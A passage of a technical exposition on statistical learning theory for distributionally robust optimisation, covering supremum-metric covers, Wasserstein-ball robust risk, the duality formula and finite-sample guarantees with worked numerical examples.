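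The same u-cover of F therefore works for the robust problem. Replacing f by the nearest member of the cover changes the robust risk and the robust empirical risk by at most u each, so this adds 4u to the bound on excess risk, as it does for ordinary risk. We still have to show that the robust risk and the robust empirical risk of a fixed function are close, and the proof depends on the kind of shift.

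No distance smaller than the supremum distance bounds the difference between the robust risks of f and g for every set of distributions. If the set contains only the distribution with all its mass at one point z, the robust risks differ by exactly |f(z) − g(z)|.

### Two losses that agree on the data

An example from Lee and Raginsky shows how distance on the training distribution fails. The training distribution P is uniform on [0, 1], but the domain is [0, 2]. The class contains two losses, f₀, which equals 1 everywhere, and f₁, which equals 0 below 1 and α from 1 upwards. Let α = 10, and let the robust risk allow every distribution within order-1 Wasserstein distance 0.02 of P.

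The ordinary risk of f₁ is 0. The worst distribution for f₁ moves the mass nearest to 1 onto the point 1. Moving everything above 0.8 shifts a mass of 0.2 by an average distance of 0.1, which uses up the radius of 0.02. So the robust risk of f₁ is 10 × 0.2 = 2, compared with 1 for f₀. For order p and radius ρ, the robust risk of f₁ is α (p+1)^(1/(p+1)) ρ^(p/(p+1)), as long as this is at most α.

The function f₁ and the function that is 0 everywhere agree below 1, so every distance that averages under P is zero between them, and with probability one they also agree on the whole sample. A cover in such a distance could therefore use the zero function to represent f₁ at every scale, even though their robust risks are 0 and 2. The supremum distance between them is 10, so a fine cover in the supremum metric must represent them by different functions.

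The difference cannot be seen in the sample, but it can be seen from the formula for f₁, which the robust empirical minimiser uses. With ten sampled points, the robust minimiser returns f₁ only if all of them lie below 0.8, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Ordinary ERM always returns f₁.

Lee and Raginsky also observe that α can grow without changing the Rademacher complexity of the class. If α is changed to 1,000 and the radius to 0.0002, the robust empirical minimiser with ten points still returns f₁ 11% of the time, but the excess robust risk is then 19 instead of 1. The Rademacher complexity is 0.12 in both cases because it depends only on losses at sampled points, so no bound on excess robust risk can depend on that complexity alone. The entropy integral rises from 3.7 to 416.

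### When the shift only reweights the data

Another kind of shift changes how often data points occur but never produces a point that P could not. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies this case. Such a distribution Q has a weight function L = dQ/dP, with mean 1 under P, and R(Q, f) is the average of L·f under P. In the example above, no reweighting puts any mass above 1, so the robust risk of f₁ is 0 at every radius.

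For order k = 2, the constraint on Q is that half the mean of (L − 1)² is at most ρ. Since L has mean 1, the mean of L² equals 1 plus the mean of (L − 1)², so it is at most 1 + 2ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|R(Q, f) − R(Q, g)| ≤ E[L |f − g|] ≤ √(E L²) √(E (f − g)²) ≤ √(1 + 2ρ) ‖f − g‖₂,

with all expectations under P and ‖f − g‖₂ the root-mean-square, or L₂, distance. Taking suprema over Q as before, the robust risks of f and g differ by at most √(1 + 2ρ) times their L₂ distance.

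With ρ = 4.5, the set includes every distribution that puts all its mass on a group making up at least 10% of the population, and the factor is √10, about 3.2. Two threshold functions that differ on 1% of the population have supremum distance 1 but L₂ distance 0.1, so their robust risks differ by at most 0.32.

For other orders k above 1, the same steps with Hölder's inequality give the L_{k*} distance in place of the L₂ distance, where k* = k/(k − 1), and the factor becomes (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). As k falls towards 1, k* grows without limit (it is 11 at k = 1.1) and the distance approaches the largest difference on the support of P, so we are led back to the supremum metric for reweightings that allow very large weights.

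A complete proof must also handle the robust empirical risk, which reweights the sample, and the relevant distance there is L₂ on the sampled points. Duchi and Namkoong meet this requirement with a supremum cover, which is valid for both distributions. Zhou and Liu use Rademacher complexity instead, so their bounds remain finite for classes such as the intervals, which have no finite supremum cover.

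### Brackets and covers under every distribution

One supremum cover also controls the other common measures of richness. For p ≥ 1, the L_p(Q) distance between f and g is the p-th root of the average of |f − g|^p under Q. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, and it contains every function that lies between them at every point. Its width is the L_p(Q) distance between the two. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets of a given width that together contain the class. Deng and colleagues use the fact that if g is within u of f in the supremum metric, then f lies in the bracket from g − u to g + u, which has width 2u under every Q. Conversely, the midpoint of a bracket of width 2u is within u of everything inside it. So, for every Q and every p,

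L_p(Q) covering number at u ≤ L_p(Q) bracketing number at 2u ≤ N(F, u).

Deng and colleagues apply the same bound to the perturbed losses. A u-cover of the predictors gives an Lu-cover of the losses f⁺, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Their bound for ReLU networks therefore holds for any test distribution, including those concentrated on low-dimensional sets.

The inequalities do not reverse. For the threshold functions, cutting the real line at the quantiles of Q gives 25 pieces of probability at most 0.04 each. The thresholds within one piece form a bracket of L₂ width at most 0.2, so 25 brackets are enough at u = 0.1 for any Q. But the cuts depend on Q, and no finite set of functions works for all Q at once. This dependence matters for robust learning because the worst distribution for f need not be the worst for g, and the stability inequality compares f and g only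 if they are close under every distribution in the set.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. Suppose the forester's data come from a wet spring, with dryness between 0 and 0.1, and the next spring brings a drought. Two lines start at 0.5 when dryness is 0, and one falls to 0 while the other rises to 1 at dryness 1. The flat line at 0.5 is within 0.05 of both on the data, but it is 0.5 away from both at dryness 1. A supremum cover at scale 0.1 contains a function within 0.1 of each line at every dryness, so the approximation error is at most 0.1 in any spring.

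But a cover limits only the rounding error. The wet-spring sample gives little evidence about which of the two lines is right, and a finer cover does not add any. If the forester knows the ratio of the new input density to the old one, weighting each sampled loss by that ratio makes the weighted average an unbiased estimate of the new risk. Replacing f by a cover member then changes this average by at most u times the average weight, whose expected value is 1, while the sampling error grows with the size of the weights.

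When the weights are unknown, a common approach is to add a penalty for the shift. The discrepancy between P and Q is the largest value of |R(P, f) − R(Q, f)| over the class, and the best function under P has an excess risk under Q of at most twice the discrepancy. Brock and Nagler (2026) show in *Beyond Discrepancy* that this bound can be far too pessimistic. In a simple case of their linear-regression setting, there is one feature, the outcome is pure noise, and slopes range from −1 to 1. If the mean square of the feature rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the risk of slope b rises by 0.4b², so the discrepancy is 0.4 and the bound allows an extra excess risk of 0.8 at any sample size. But the best slope is 0 under both distributions, and the shift only multiplies the excess risk of a fitted slope by five, so it still vanishes as the sample grows. A change in the noise level alone also makes the discrepancy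 positive without changing the best predictor.

### Dependent data

Symmetrisation swaps points between two independent samples, so it fails for data such as daily measurements, where each observation depends on the last. Brackets avoid it. Suppose f lies between a lower function l and an upper function h whose averages under P differ by at most 2u. Then

R(Pₙ, f) − R(P, f) ≤ [R(Pₙ, h) − R(P, h)] + 2u,

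because f ≤ h on the sample and f ≥ l under P. The same works in the other direction with l. It is enough that sample averages converge for the finitely many functions at the ends of the brackets, whatever the reason for the convergence.

A finite cover in L₂(P) does not guarantee that sample averages are close to true averages across a class. Consider the indicators of all finite subsets of [0, 1], with P uniform. They are all at L₂(P) distance zero from the zero function, so that function alone covers the class at every scale. Yet for any sample, the indicator of the sampled points has sample average 1 and true average 0. No finite set of brackets of width below 1 contains this class.

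For a single function, the β-mixing coefficient measures how much dependence weakens the error bound. At lag k, it is the largest total variation distance between the joint distribution of the past and the future from k steps ahead, and the product of their marginal distributions. If we cut 10,000 observations into 200 blocks of 50 and treat the odd and even blocks separately, the 100 block averages in each group behave like independent numbers, except for an added failure probability of about 100 times the coefficient at lag 50. With losses in [0, 1] and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error for one function by 0.14, compared with 0.012 for independent observations. The union bound over the brackets proceeds as before. Deng and colleagues note that rates for nonparametric maximum likelihood also use bracketing entropy.

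### What the supremum metric costs

For functions of smoothness s on the d-dimensional cube, the entropy exponent is d/s in both the supremum metric and L₂, so the choice between them changes only constants. Suppose the cube is divided into m cells, each containing a bump of height u that points up or down. With smoothness s, m can be of order u^(−d/s). At least 2^(m/8) of the 2^m sign patterns differ from one another in at least m/8 cells, so the corresponding functions are a constant fraction of u apart in L₂ as well. The entropy orders that Ou and Bölcskei found for deep ReLU networks with bounded weights also hold in every L_p.

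For indicator classes such as thresholds and intervals, the supremum-metric covering numbers are infinite at small radii, although the VC dimensions are only 1 and 2. Robust learning need not be hard for these classes. For example, if P is uniform on [0, 1] and the loss is 1 up to a threshold t and 0 beyond it, the robust risk over the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P is t + √(2ρ), as long as this is at most 1, and so changes smoothly with t.

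Networks lie between these cases. Without a limit on the weights, the supremum covering number is infinite, but for networks with S parameters, depth D and outputs in [−1, 1], Deng and colleagues list a 2019 bound of u^(−CSD log S) on the covering number under every Q. For networks without biases and with bounded weight-matrix norms, they list the 2017 bound of order u^(−2) and a 2019 bound of order u^(−1/2) on the metric entropy at the sampled points. The u^(−1/2) bound also covers convolutional networks, and neither exponent involves the number of parameters.

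For linear scores, the metric entropy can be far larger in the supremum metric than in L₂ distance. Suppose the weights and inputs have length at most 1. With d features, the supremum metric entropy at scale u is at least d log(1/u), which is 2.3 million for a million features at u = 0.1. The L₂(Q) entropy is at most 4/u², or 400 at the same scale, for any number of features and any distribution Q. This follows from Sudakov's lower bound with constant 2, because the Gaussian process whose increments have standard deviations equal to the L₂(Q) distances has an expected maximum of at most 1.

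### Covers at the sampled points

An intermediate choice is to take the supremum over n points instead of the whole domain. Let N(F, u, n) be the largest covering number under this distance, over all sets of n points. This number never exceeds N(F, u).

The fat-shattering dimension controls this number. At scale γ, it is the largest number of points for which one can choose levels so that, for every pattern of above and below, some function in the class is at least γ/2 above or below the levels in that pattern. For zero–one functions and γ up to 1, it equals the VC dimension. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) proves that if functions are bounded by B and have dimension v < n at scale u, then

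N(F, u, n) ≤ (2eBn / (uv))^v.

Suppose the class of linear scores shatters m points at scale γ. Then for any signs σᵢ, there are two weight vectors w and w′, on opposite sides of the levels, with σᵢ(w − w′)·xᵢ ≥ γ at every point. Summing over the points and using ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2, we get ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≥ mγ/2. The average of ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖² over all signs is at most m, so m ≤ 4/γ². At γ = 0.1 the dimension is at most 400, and the formula gives a metric entropy of at most 2,900 on 10,000 points.

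The table compares metric entropies at u = 0.1.

| Class | Supremum, whole domain | L₂ under any one Q | Supremum, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves with Lipschitz constant 1, starting at 0 | 6.2 | at most 6.2 | at most 6.2 |
| Thresholds | infinite | at most 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Linear scores, a million features | at least 2.3 million | at most 400 | at most 2,900 |

The fat-shattering dimension is defined on the whole domain, without reference to P, so it also bounds L₂ covers under every distribution. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) gives the known bounds for functions with values in [−1, 1]. The L₂ covering number at scale u is at most (2/u) to a power proportional to the dimension at a scale proportional to u. For some distribution, it is also at least exponential in the dimension at scale 2u. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*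 (2023) recalls a 1997 theorem that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite, and removes a squared logarithmic factor from the bound on the number of samples required.

A class that shatters v points at scale γ needs at least 2^v functions for a cover at any scale below γ/2, because functions on opposite sides of a level differ by at least γ. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) constructs covers at scales just above γ/2. If the values span a range r, at most n^(7v log n) functions are needed to cover the class at scale (r + γ)/4, and repeating the step inside each ball halves the excess over γ/2 each time. The logarithm in the exponent makes the bound large. For intervals and 10,000 points, the bound on the metric entropy after one step is more than 1,000, whereas the 2010 formula gives 25 at u = 0.1 and counting the labellings gives 17.7.

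*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) relaxes the cover further by letting it ignore a fraction ε of the points. Reweighting of order 2 can increase the weight of these points, but by Cauchy–Schwarz their total weight is at most √((1 + 2ρ)ε). With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 4.5, this bound is 0.32, so a cover that ignores 1% of the sample may give no control over nearly a third of the weight after reweighting.

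Covers at the sampled points are enough if the altered distributions only reweight the sample, because the stability inequality then holds with the largest difference at those points, however extreme the weights. The inequality fails if the alterations move points, since f₁ and the zero function agree on the sample but not everywhere. When each input has a finite number K of alternatives, one can cover the class at all nK points instead, and the metric entropy depends on K only through log K. With 1,000 alternatives for each of 10,000 inputs, the bound for the linear scores rises from 2,900 to 5,600. A continuous set of alternatives must first be reduced to a finite one, which requires losses that vary smoothly with the input.

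## What is guaranteed against shifts within a Wasserstein ball?

Shifts that move data points are the case in which robust learning needs covers over the whole domain. A Wasserstein ball describes such shifts with a single number, the radius ρ. Suppose that moving a unit of probability from z to z′ costs d(z, z′)^p, where d is a distance on the domain. The Wasserstein distance W_p(P, Q) is the p-th root of the least total cost of turning P into Q. The ball of radius ρ around P contains every Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ρ, and the robust risk is

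R_ρ(P, f) = sup R(Q, f), with the supremum over all Q in the ball.

A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ and any order p contains the distribution in which the whole population has moved by ρ. The orders differ in how far a small group can move. With ρ = 0.1, the order-1 ball lets 10% of the population move by a distance of 1, and the order-2 ball lets only 1% move that far.

### Replacing the search over distributions by a price

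The supremum runs over an enormous set of distributions, but a duality formula reduces it to a search over one number λ. Lee and Raginsky take the formula from Gao and Kleywegt, who proved it for upper semicontinuous losses:

R_ρ(P, f) = min { λρ^p + E φ(Z) }, over all λ ≥ 0, where φ(z) = sup { f(z′) − λ d(z, z′)^p }, over all z′.

Here Z has distribution P, and φ depends on both λ and f. Suppose an opponent moves points to raise the average loss, with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost. For a point at z, the opponent picks the destination z′ that maximises the loss minus the penalty, and φ(z) is that maximum. The opponent has a transport budget of ρ^p, and λρ^p is the penalty for using all of it.

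One half of the formula has a short proof. Let Q be in the ball, and pair each Z from P with a Z′ from Q so that the average of d(Z, Z′)^p is as small as possible. By the definition of φ, f(Z′) ≤ φ(Z) + λ d(Z, Z′)^p. The average of the last term is at most λρ^p, so R(Q, f) is at most λρ^p + E φ(Z) for every λ ≥ 0. It is harder to prove that some λ makes this bound equal to the robust risk. For the non-robust loss f₁ of the two-hypothesis example, with p = 1 and ρ = 0.02, the best λ is 50. The worst-case shift then moves every point for which the gain of 10 exceeds 50 times the distance moved, which means every point within 0.2 of the jump. The two terms of the formula are 1 each, which gives the robust risk of 2 found earlier.

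The formula expresses the robust risk as an average over P plus a term that does not depend on the data. A sample can estimate averages over P, so the theory of empirical minimisers applies to the functions φ.

### The excess robust risk of the robust empirical minimiser

Let f̂ be the robust empirical minimiser, the member of F with the smallest R_ρ(Pₙ, f). Theorem 2 of Lee and Raginsky assumes that the domain has a finite diameter, written diam, and that all losses lie in [0, M] and have Lipschitz constant L in the data point z. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess robust risk of f̂ is then at most

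48 C(F)/√n + 48 L diam^p / (ρ^(p−1) √n) + 3M √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

The proof has five steps.

1. *Split the excess.* Let f* have the smallest robust risk in F. Since f̂ has the smallest robust empirical risk, the excess is at most [R_ρ(P, f̂) − R_ρ(Pₙ, f̂)] + [R_ρ(Pₙ, f*) − R_ρ(P, f*)], as for ordinary risk.
2. *Use one price on both sides.* Let λ̂ be the best price for f̂ on the sample. Any price gives an upper bound on the population's robust risk, so we may use λ̂ there too. The terms λ̂ρ^p cancel, and the first bracket is at most the population average of φ minus its sample average, for λ = λ̂ and f = f̂. In the second bracket we use the best price for f* on the population. That price and f* do not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.
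3. *Bound the price.* A point may stay where it is, so φ is never below f. At the best price, λ̂ρ^p is therefore at most the robust empirical risk of f̂ minus its ordinary empirical risk. Moving mass by an average distance of at most ρ raises an average loss by at most Lρ. Hence λ̂ ≤ L ρ^(−(p−1)).
4. *Cover the pairs (f, λ).* At a fixed price, replacing f by g changes φ by at most ‖f − g‖. At a fixed loss, changing the price by s changes φ by at most s · diam^p. A (u/2)-cover of F, combined with a grid of prices that adds an error of at most u/2, gives a u-cover of all the functions φ.
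5. *Integrate.* The logarithm of the number of pairs is the sum of two logarithms, and the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. The entropy integral therefore splits in two. The part for F is the integral of √(log N(F, u/2)), which is 2C(F). The part for the prices is at most 2L diam^p/ρ^(p−1). Chaining and symmetrisation multiply both by 24/√n.

The constant 24 for ordinary risk becomes 48 because the proof covers F at half the scale and uses the other half for rounding the dual variable. Giving the cover of F nearly all of the scale would bring the 48 close to 24 but make the second term larger. In the third term, 2M comes from the first bracket and M from the second. McDiarmid's inequality, applied as for ordinary risk, gives only M for the first bracket, so the 3 could be a 2.

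For the forester's straight lines, the distance between two districts is the difference in dryness plus the difference in burnt share. The lines have slope at most 1, so L = 1. We also have diam = 2 and M = 1, and the exact covering numbers of the lines give C(F) ≤ 0.76. With δ = 0.05, the terms of the bound, each multiplied by √n, are as follows.

| | p = 1, any ρ | p = 2, ρ = 0.1 | p = 2, ρ = 0.01 |
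|---|---|---|---|
| Richness of the class | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Search over prices | 96 | 1,920 | 19,200 |
| Confidence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Samples for a bound of 0.1 | 1.9 million | 384 million | 37 billion |

The middle term dominates for such a small class. It depends on the length of the interval of Lagrange multipliers, where the multiplier is the rate at which the robust risk rises with the budget. For p = 1 the budget is ρ, and the risk rises by at most L per unit of budget. For p = 2 the budget is b = ρ². The largest possible rise in risk is L√b, and its slope L/(2√b) grows without limit as b shrinks.

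### Losses that are not Lipschitz

Theorem 2 requires every loss in the class to be Lipschitz, which excludes losses with jumps. Theorem 3 requires a growth bound on only one loss, some f₀ in F with f₀(z) ≤ C₀ d(z, z₀)^p for a constant C₀ and a point z₀. In least squares, the predictor that always returns 0 has the loss y², which satisfies this bound with p = 2 and C₀ = 1. The other losses can have jumps, provided that they are bounded and upper semicontinuous and that C(F) is finite.

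The proof changes only in step 3. Since φ is never negative, λ̂ρ^p is at most the smallest robust empirical risk in the class, which is at most that of f₀. The interval of prices then has length C₀ 2^(p−1) (1 + (diam/ρ)^p), and the middle term of the bound becomes

24 C₀ (2 diam)^p (1 + (diam/ρ)^p) / √n.

This decreases as ρ grows. With a larger radius, a loss that jumps just outside the data has a visibly higher robust risk on the sample than f₀, so it is easier to reject.

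The assumption about f₀ can be dropped. No robust risk exceeds M, so the same argument gives λ̂ ≤ M/ρ^p for every bounded class.

Both theorems also overstate what the search over prices costs. All the functions φ take values in [0, M], so a single constant covers them at every scale above M/2. The proof nevertheless integrates the part for the prices up to scales of order L diam^p/ρ^(p−1), which is 40 in the second column of the table. If the integral stops at M/2 and the prices run up to M/ρ^p, the middle term is at most

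12 M √(2 + p log(diam/ρ)) / √n

for any radius up to diam. For the forester with p = 2, this replaces 1,920 by 34 at ρ = 0.1, and 19,200 by 43 at ρ = 0.01. About 550,000 samples then give a bound of 0.1 at ρ = 0.1, instead of 384 million. The rapid growth at small radii is thus an artefact of the proof. Lee and Raginsky's own Theorem 1, which bounds the robust risk of every function in the class from the data, already has an allowance of only M√(log(λ + 1)/n) for the price. But it rounds the price up to a whole number, which adds ρ^p to the bound at every sample size.

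### The bound for a Gaussian-kernel class

For a class with infinitely many parameters, Lee and Raginsky take least squares with predictors from the ball of radius r in a Gaussian-kernel space. Inputs have length at most r₀, outcomes lie in [−B, B] and p is 1. Their Corollary 2 bounds the excess robust risk by

[C₁ (r² + Br) + 192√2 (r + B)(1 + r√2/σ) √(r₀² + B²) + 6(r² + B²) √(log(2/δ)/2)] / √n,

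where σ is the width of the kernel and C₁ depends only on σ, r₀ and the number of inputs d. The rate is 1/√n although the class is infinite-dimensional, because its entropy integral is finite.

The constant C₁ is large because the Cucker–Zhou covering bound is large. With r₀ = σ = 1, C₁ is about 297,000 for one input and about 10²⁹ for ten. For one input and r = B = 1, the risk bound falls to 0.1 at about 35 trillion samples. Zigzag covers reduce its first term from about 594,000 to about 700, and the bound then falls to 0.1 at about 660 million samples.

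### Moving to a new domain

A learner may have labelled data from one population P but need predictions for another population Q. For this case, Lee and Raginsky choose the radius from unlabelled data. They assume that an unknown invertible map T has changed the inputs but not their labels, so T(x) has the same label distribution under Q as x has under P. For example, a new sensor might read every dryness 0.05 too high. If T is also an optimal transport map from the old inputs to the new ones, then W_p(P, Q) equals the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions, which can be estimated without labels from Q.

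The procedure has three steps, here for p = 1 and more than two input dimensions.

1. Compute the distance between the n labelled inputs from P and the m unlabelled inputs from Q, by solving a linear program.
2. Add two allowances for sampling error, of order n^(−1/d) and m^(−1/d), to get a radius ρ̂ that is at least W₁(P, Q) with high probability.
3. Find the robust empirical minimiser f̂ on the labelled data with radius ρ̂.

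Theorem 4 bounds the excess risk of f̂ under Q by the bound of Theorem 2, with a slightly larger confidence term, plus 2Lρ̂. The 2Lρ̂ term arises because, for L-Lipschitz losses, the risk under any distribution in the ball is at most the robust risk and at least the robust risk minus 2Lρ̂.

The term 2Lρ̂ does not vanish with more data unless the two domains coincide. In the drifting sensor example, it is at least 0.1 for losses with Lipschitz constant 1. In ten dimensions, the allowances also shrink very slowly as the sample sizes grow.

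The theorem does not show that robust training helps here. Moving from P to Q changes the risk of each L-Lipschitz loss by at most Lρ̂, so ordinary ERM on the labelled data has an excess risk under Q of at most its excess risk under P plus 2Lρ̂. This bound is at least as good as the theorem's, and it has no term for the price. The robust minimiser has a provable advantage when the goal is to minimise the robust risk itself. Its excess robust risk tends to zero as the sample grows, while for ordinary ERM Lee and Raginsky can only bound the excess robust risk by the ordinary excess risk plus Lρ.

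### Training at a fixed price

Solving the robust problem exactly is often infeasible for neural networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore fix the price λ and minimise the sample average of φ. For each training example, their algorithm

1. moves the input by gradient ascent on f(z′) − λ d(z, z′)²;
2. takes a gradient step on the model's parameters at the moved input.

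If the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the input and λ is large enough, the first step maximises a concave function, so gradient ascent finds the true maximum. The same maximisation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units such as ELUs, which replace the ReLU's corner with an exponential curve. This training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

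The statistical part is simpler than Theorem 2 because there is no search over prices. At one fixed λ, a cover of F in the supremum metric is also a cover of the functions φ. Write b for the opponent's budget of squared distance, so that the order-2 radius is √b. Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for every f in F and every b,

robust risk at budget b ≤ λb + (sample average of φ) + error.

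The error is an entropy integral in the supremum metric divided by √n, plus a multiple of M√(t/n). Sinha and colleagues multiply the integral by the transport penalty λ. When λ is fixed in advance, the proof of Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 1 gives 24 C(F)/√n for the integral term, without the factor λ. For a model with d bounded parameters, the error is of order √(d/n).

The certificate is the right-hand side without the error term, and it can be computed from the training data. It is tightest at the budget b̂, the average squared distance by which the first step moved the training inputs. The moved sample is a distribution at transport cost b̂ from the original sample, and its average loss is exactly λb̂ plus the average of φ. By the duality formula, no distribution at transport cost b̂ or less has a larger average loss. For example, if the inputs moved by a root-mean-square distance of 0.2,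 the certificate is exact on the sample for order-2 shifts of radius 0.2 and looser for larger and smaller shifts. Sinha and colleagues also prove that b̂ is close to its population value, uniformly over the parameters.

Their main experiment trains a small convolutional network with ELU units on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They set λ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average length of an image vector. With this λ, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Ordinary training and all four robust methods reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. On images perturbed by gradient attacks, all the robust methods made fewer errors than ordinary training, and their method made the fewest when the perturbations were small. Their method did worse than the other robust methods against large perturbations, which require a λ too small for the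 theory to hold.

The certificate stayed above the worst-case test loss and was close to it near b̂, but the plotted curve omits the error term. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest applying the duality formula directly to a test sample, which needs no error term but covers only shifts of that sample.

### How large the radius must be to cover sampling error

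A robust learner can also use the radius ρ to protect against sampling error. For this, ρ should be large enough that the robust training loss R_ρ(Pₙ, f) is at least the true risk R(P, f) for every f in the class. When this holds, the minimised training objective is an upper bound on the true risk of the chosen model.

It is enough that the ball around the sample contains P. But in d > 2 dimensions this generally requires a radius of order n^(−1/d), which for a million points from the ten-dimensional cube was at least 0.114. Two papers from 2026 still rely on this condition. *Concave Certificates* (2026) bounds the gap between true and training risk by a measure of how much the losses can fluctuate within the radius. *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) shows that, if P is in the ball, the excess risk of the robust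 minimiser is at most 2Lρ:

R(P, f̂) ≤ R_ρ(Pₙ, f̂) ≤ R_ρ(Pₙ, f*) ≤ R(Pₙ, f*) + Lρ ≤ R(P, f*) + 2Lρ.

Ordinary ERM has the same bound, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of minimiser have equal worst-case guarantees.

The ball need not contain P, because only the losses in F matter. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses this to reduce the radius to order √(d/n), up to a logarithm, where d now counts the model's parameters. The case p = 1 shows how. Let f have Lipschitz constant L on an unbounded domain, with slopes that stay close to L far from the data. Then

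R_ρ(Pₙ, f) = R(Pₙ, f) + Lρ.

For a single f, the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than L√(τt/n) with probability at most e^(−t), where τ measures the spread of P. The constant L appears in both expressions, so ρ = √(τt/n) is enough whatever L is. Gao then applies the union bound to a cover of the parameter set at scale 1/n, which gives

ρ = √(τ (t + log N(1/n)) / n),

where N(1/n) is the covering number of the parameters. The rounding error is of order 1/n. With ten parameters from a set of diameter 1, a million samples from the ten-dimensional cube and t = 3, the radius is 0.017, well below the 0.114 needed to reach P.

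For p = 2, the robust risk is approximately R(Pₙ, f) plus ρ times the root-mean-square length of the gradient of f, and a similar argument works. In both cases the robust learner favours losses that vary little with the data point. A localised version of the argument replaces the covering number with a fixed point, which in some problems removes the dependence on the number of parameters.

Gao's guarantee still has a small remainder, and its radius shrinks with n, so it offers little protection against real shifts. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the remainder and allow a fixed radius. For p = 2, and for ρ between a multiple of 1/√n and about half of a critical radius, they prove that with high probability

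R_ρ(Pₙ, f) ≥ R(Q, f) for every f in F and every Q with W₂(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρₙ),

where ρₙ is of order 1/√n. If ρ = 0.1 and ρₙ = 0.02, the training objective covers all shifts of radius up to 0.089.

The robust problem becomes degenerate at the critical radius. If the budget is large enough to move the whole population to where some loss f is largest, the robust risk of f equals the maximum of f and no longer depends on the data.

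Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend the result to losses with corners, including those of ReLU networks, and to general transport costs. Their proof turns the sampling error into a loss of radius. Suppose the sample average of φ falls short of the population average by ε at price λ. Extra budget of ε/λ is worth exactly ε at that price, so it makes up for the shortfall. This works if the price cannot be close to zero, and a budget well below the critical one guarantees that. Le and Malick show that the shortfall divided by λ is at most α/√n, uniformly over F and over all prices above some λ_low. Their constant is

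α = 48 (M + 1/λ_low)(I + 2/λ_low) + (2M/λ_low) √(2 log(2/δ)),

where I is the entropy integral in the supremum metric, computed from packing numbers, and M is the largest absolute loss. Once n is large enough, the robust training loss is at least the true risk for every f whenever the budget exceeds α/√n.

For squared distance, a budget of order 1/√n corresponds to a Wasserstein-2 radius of order n^(−1/4). At a million samples, n^(−1/4) is 0.032, while the n^(−1/2) rate of Azizian and colleagues is 0.001. Le and Malick therefore have the more general theorem but a larger minimum radius when p = 2. Their constants are also large. Le and Malick give λ_low explicitly only for linear and logistic regression. For linear regression it is at least ½, so with M = I = 1 and δ = 0.05 their formula gives α of about 730. With a hundred million samples, the smallest budget is then 0.073, which is a radius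 of 0.27.

The three guarantees assume the following.

| | Smallest radius | Remainder | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | √(d/n), up to logarithms | order 1/n for p = 1, d/n for p = 2 | Moving P by a given distance requires a large enough relative entropy. For p = 1, losses are Lipschitz and keep their steepest slope far out; for p = 2, gradients are Lipschitz |
| Azizian and colleagues | n^(−1/2), for p = 2 | none | Compact convex domain; twice differentiable losses; the mean squared gradient under P is bounded away from zero over the class |
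| Le and Malick | n^(−1/2) for p = 1, n^(−1/4) for p = 2 | none | Compact domain; continuous losses; class compact in the supremum metric with finite entropy integral; positive critical radius |

For p = 1, Gao's condition on P holds for every bounded distribution and every distribution with Gaussian-like tails. The condition is stricter for p = 2.

In practice, people often choose the radius by cross-validation, but these theorems do not imply that this radius will match the theoretical value. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) therefore distinguishes among the radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation, the radius with the smallest test loss, and the smallest radius at which the robust training loss is at least the test loss in 95% of trials.

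### When the network grows with the sample

Theorem 2 compares the robust minimiser with the best function in a fixed class. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the minimiser with the best function of smoothness s in d inputs, which the class may not contain. The paper assumes that s is at least 1, that the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction error and that the outcomes have exponentially decaying tails.

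Their class consists of ReLU networks of width W and depth q. A product of weight-matrix norms is at most K, which limits the Lipschitz constant of every network to K. For inputs in a bounded region, the metric entropy in the supremum metric is of order at most W²q log(1 + Kq/u). The bound K therefore appears only inside the logarithm. For networks that are wide enough relative to K, the expected excess robust risk is, up to constants, at most

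√(W²q log(Kq) / n) · log n + K^(−s/(d+1)) + ρK.

The first term is the sampling error and the second the approximation error. A larger K allows a better approximation but increases the third term, because a network with steep slopes can lose more when the data move. Liu and colleagues choose K = n^((d+1)/(2d+3s)), which gives the rate

n^(−s/(2d+3s)) + ρ n^((d+1)/(2d+3s)), up to logarithms.

With ten inputs, s = 2 and a million samples, the first part, n^(−1/13), is 0.35 and K is about 345. At a radius of 0.1, the second part is about 35, so the bound is useless. The second part is no larger than the first only if ρ is at most about 0.001. Unlike the bound in Theorem 2, this bound grows with the sample size at a fixed radius.

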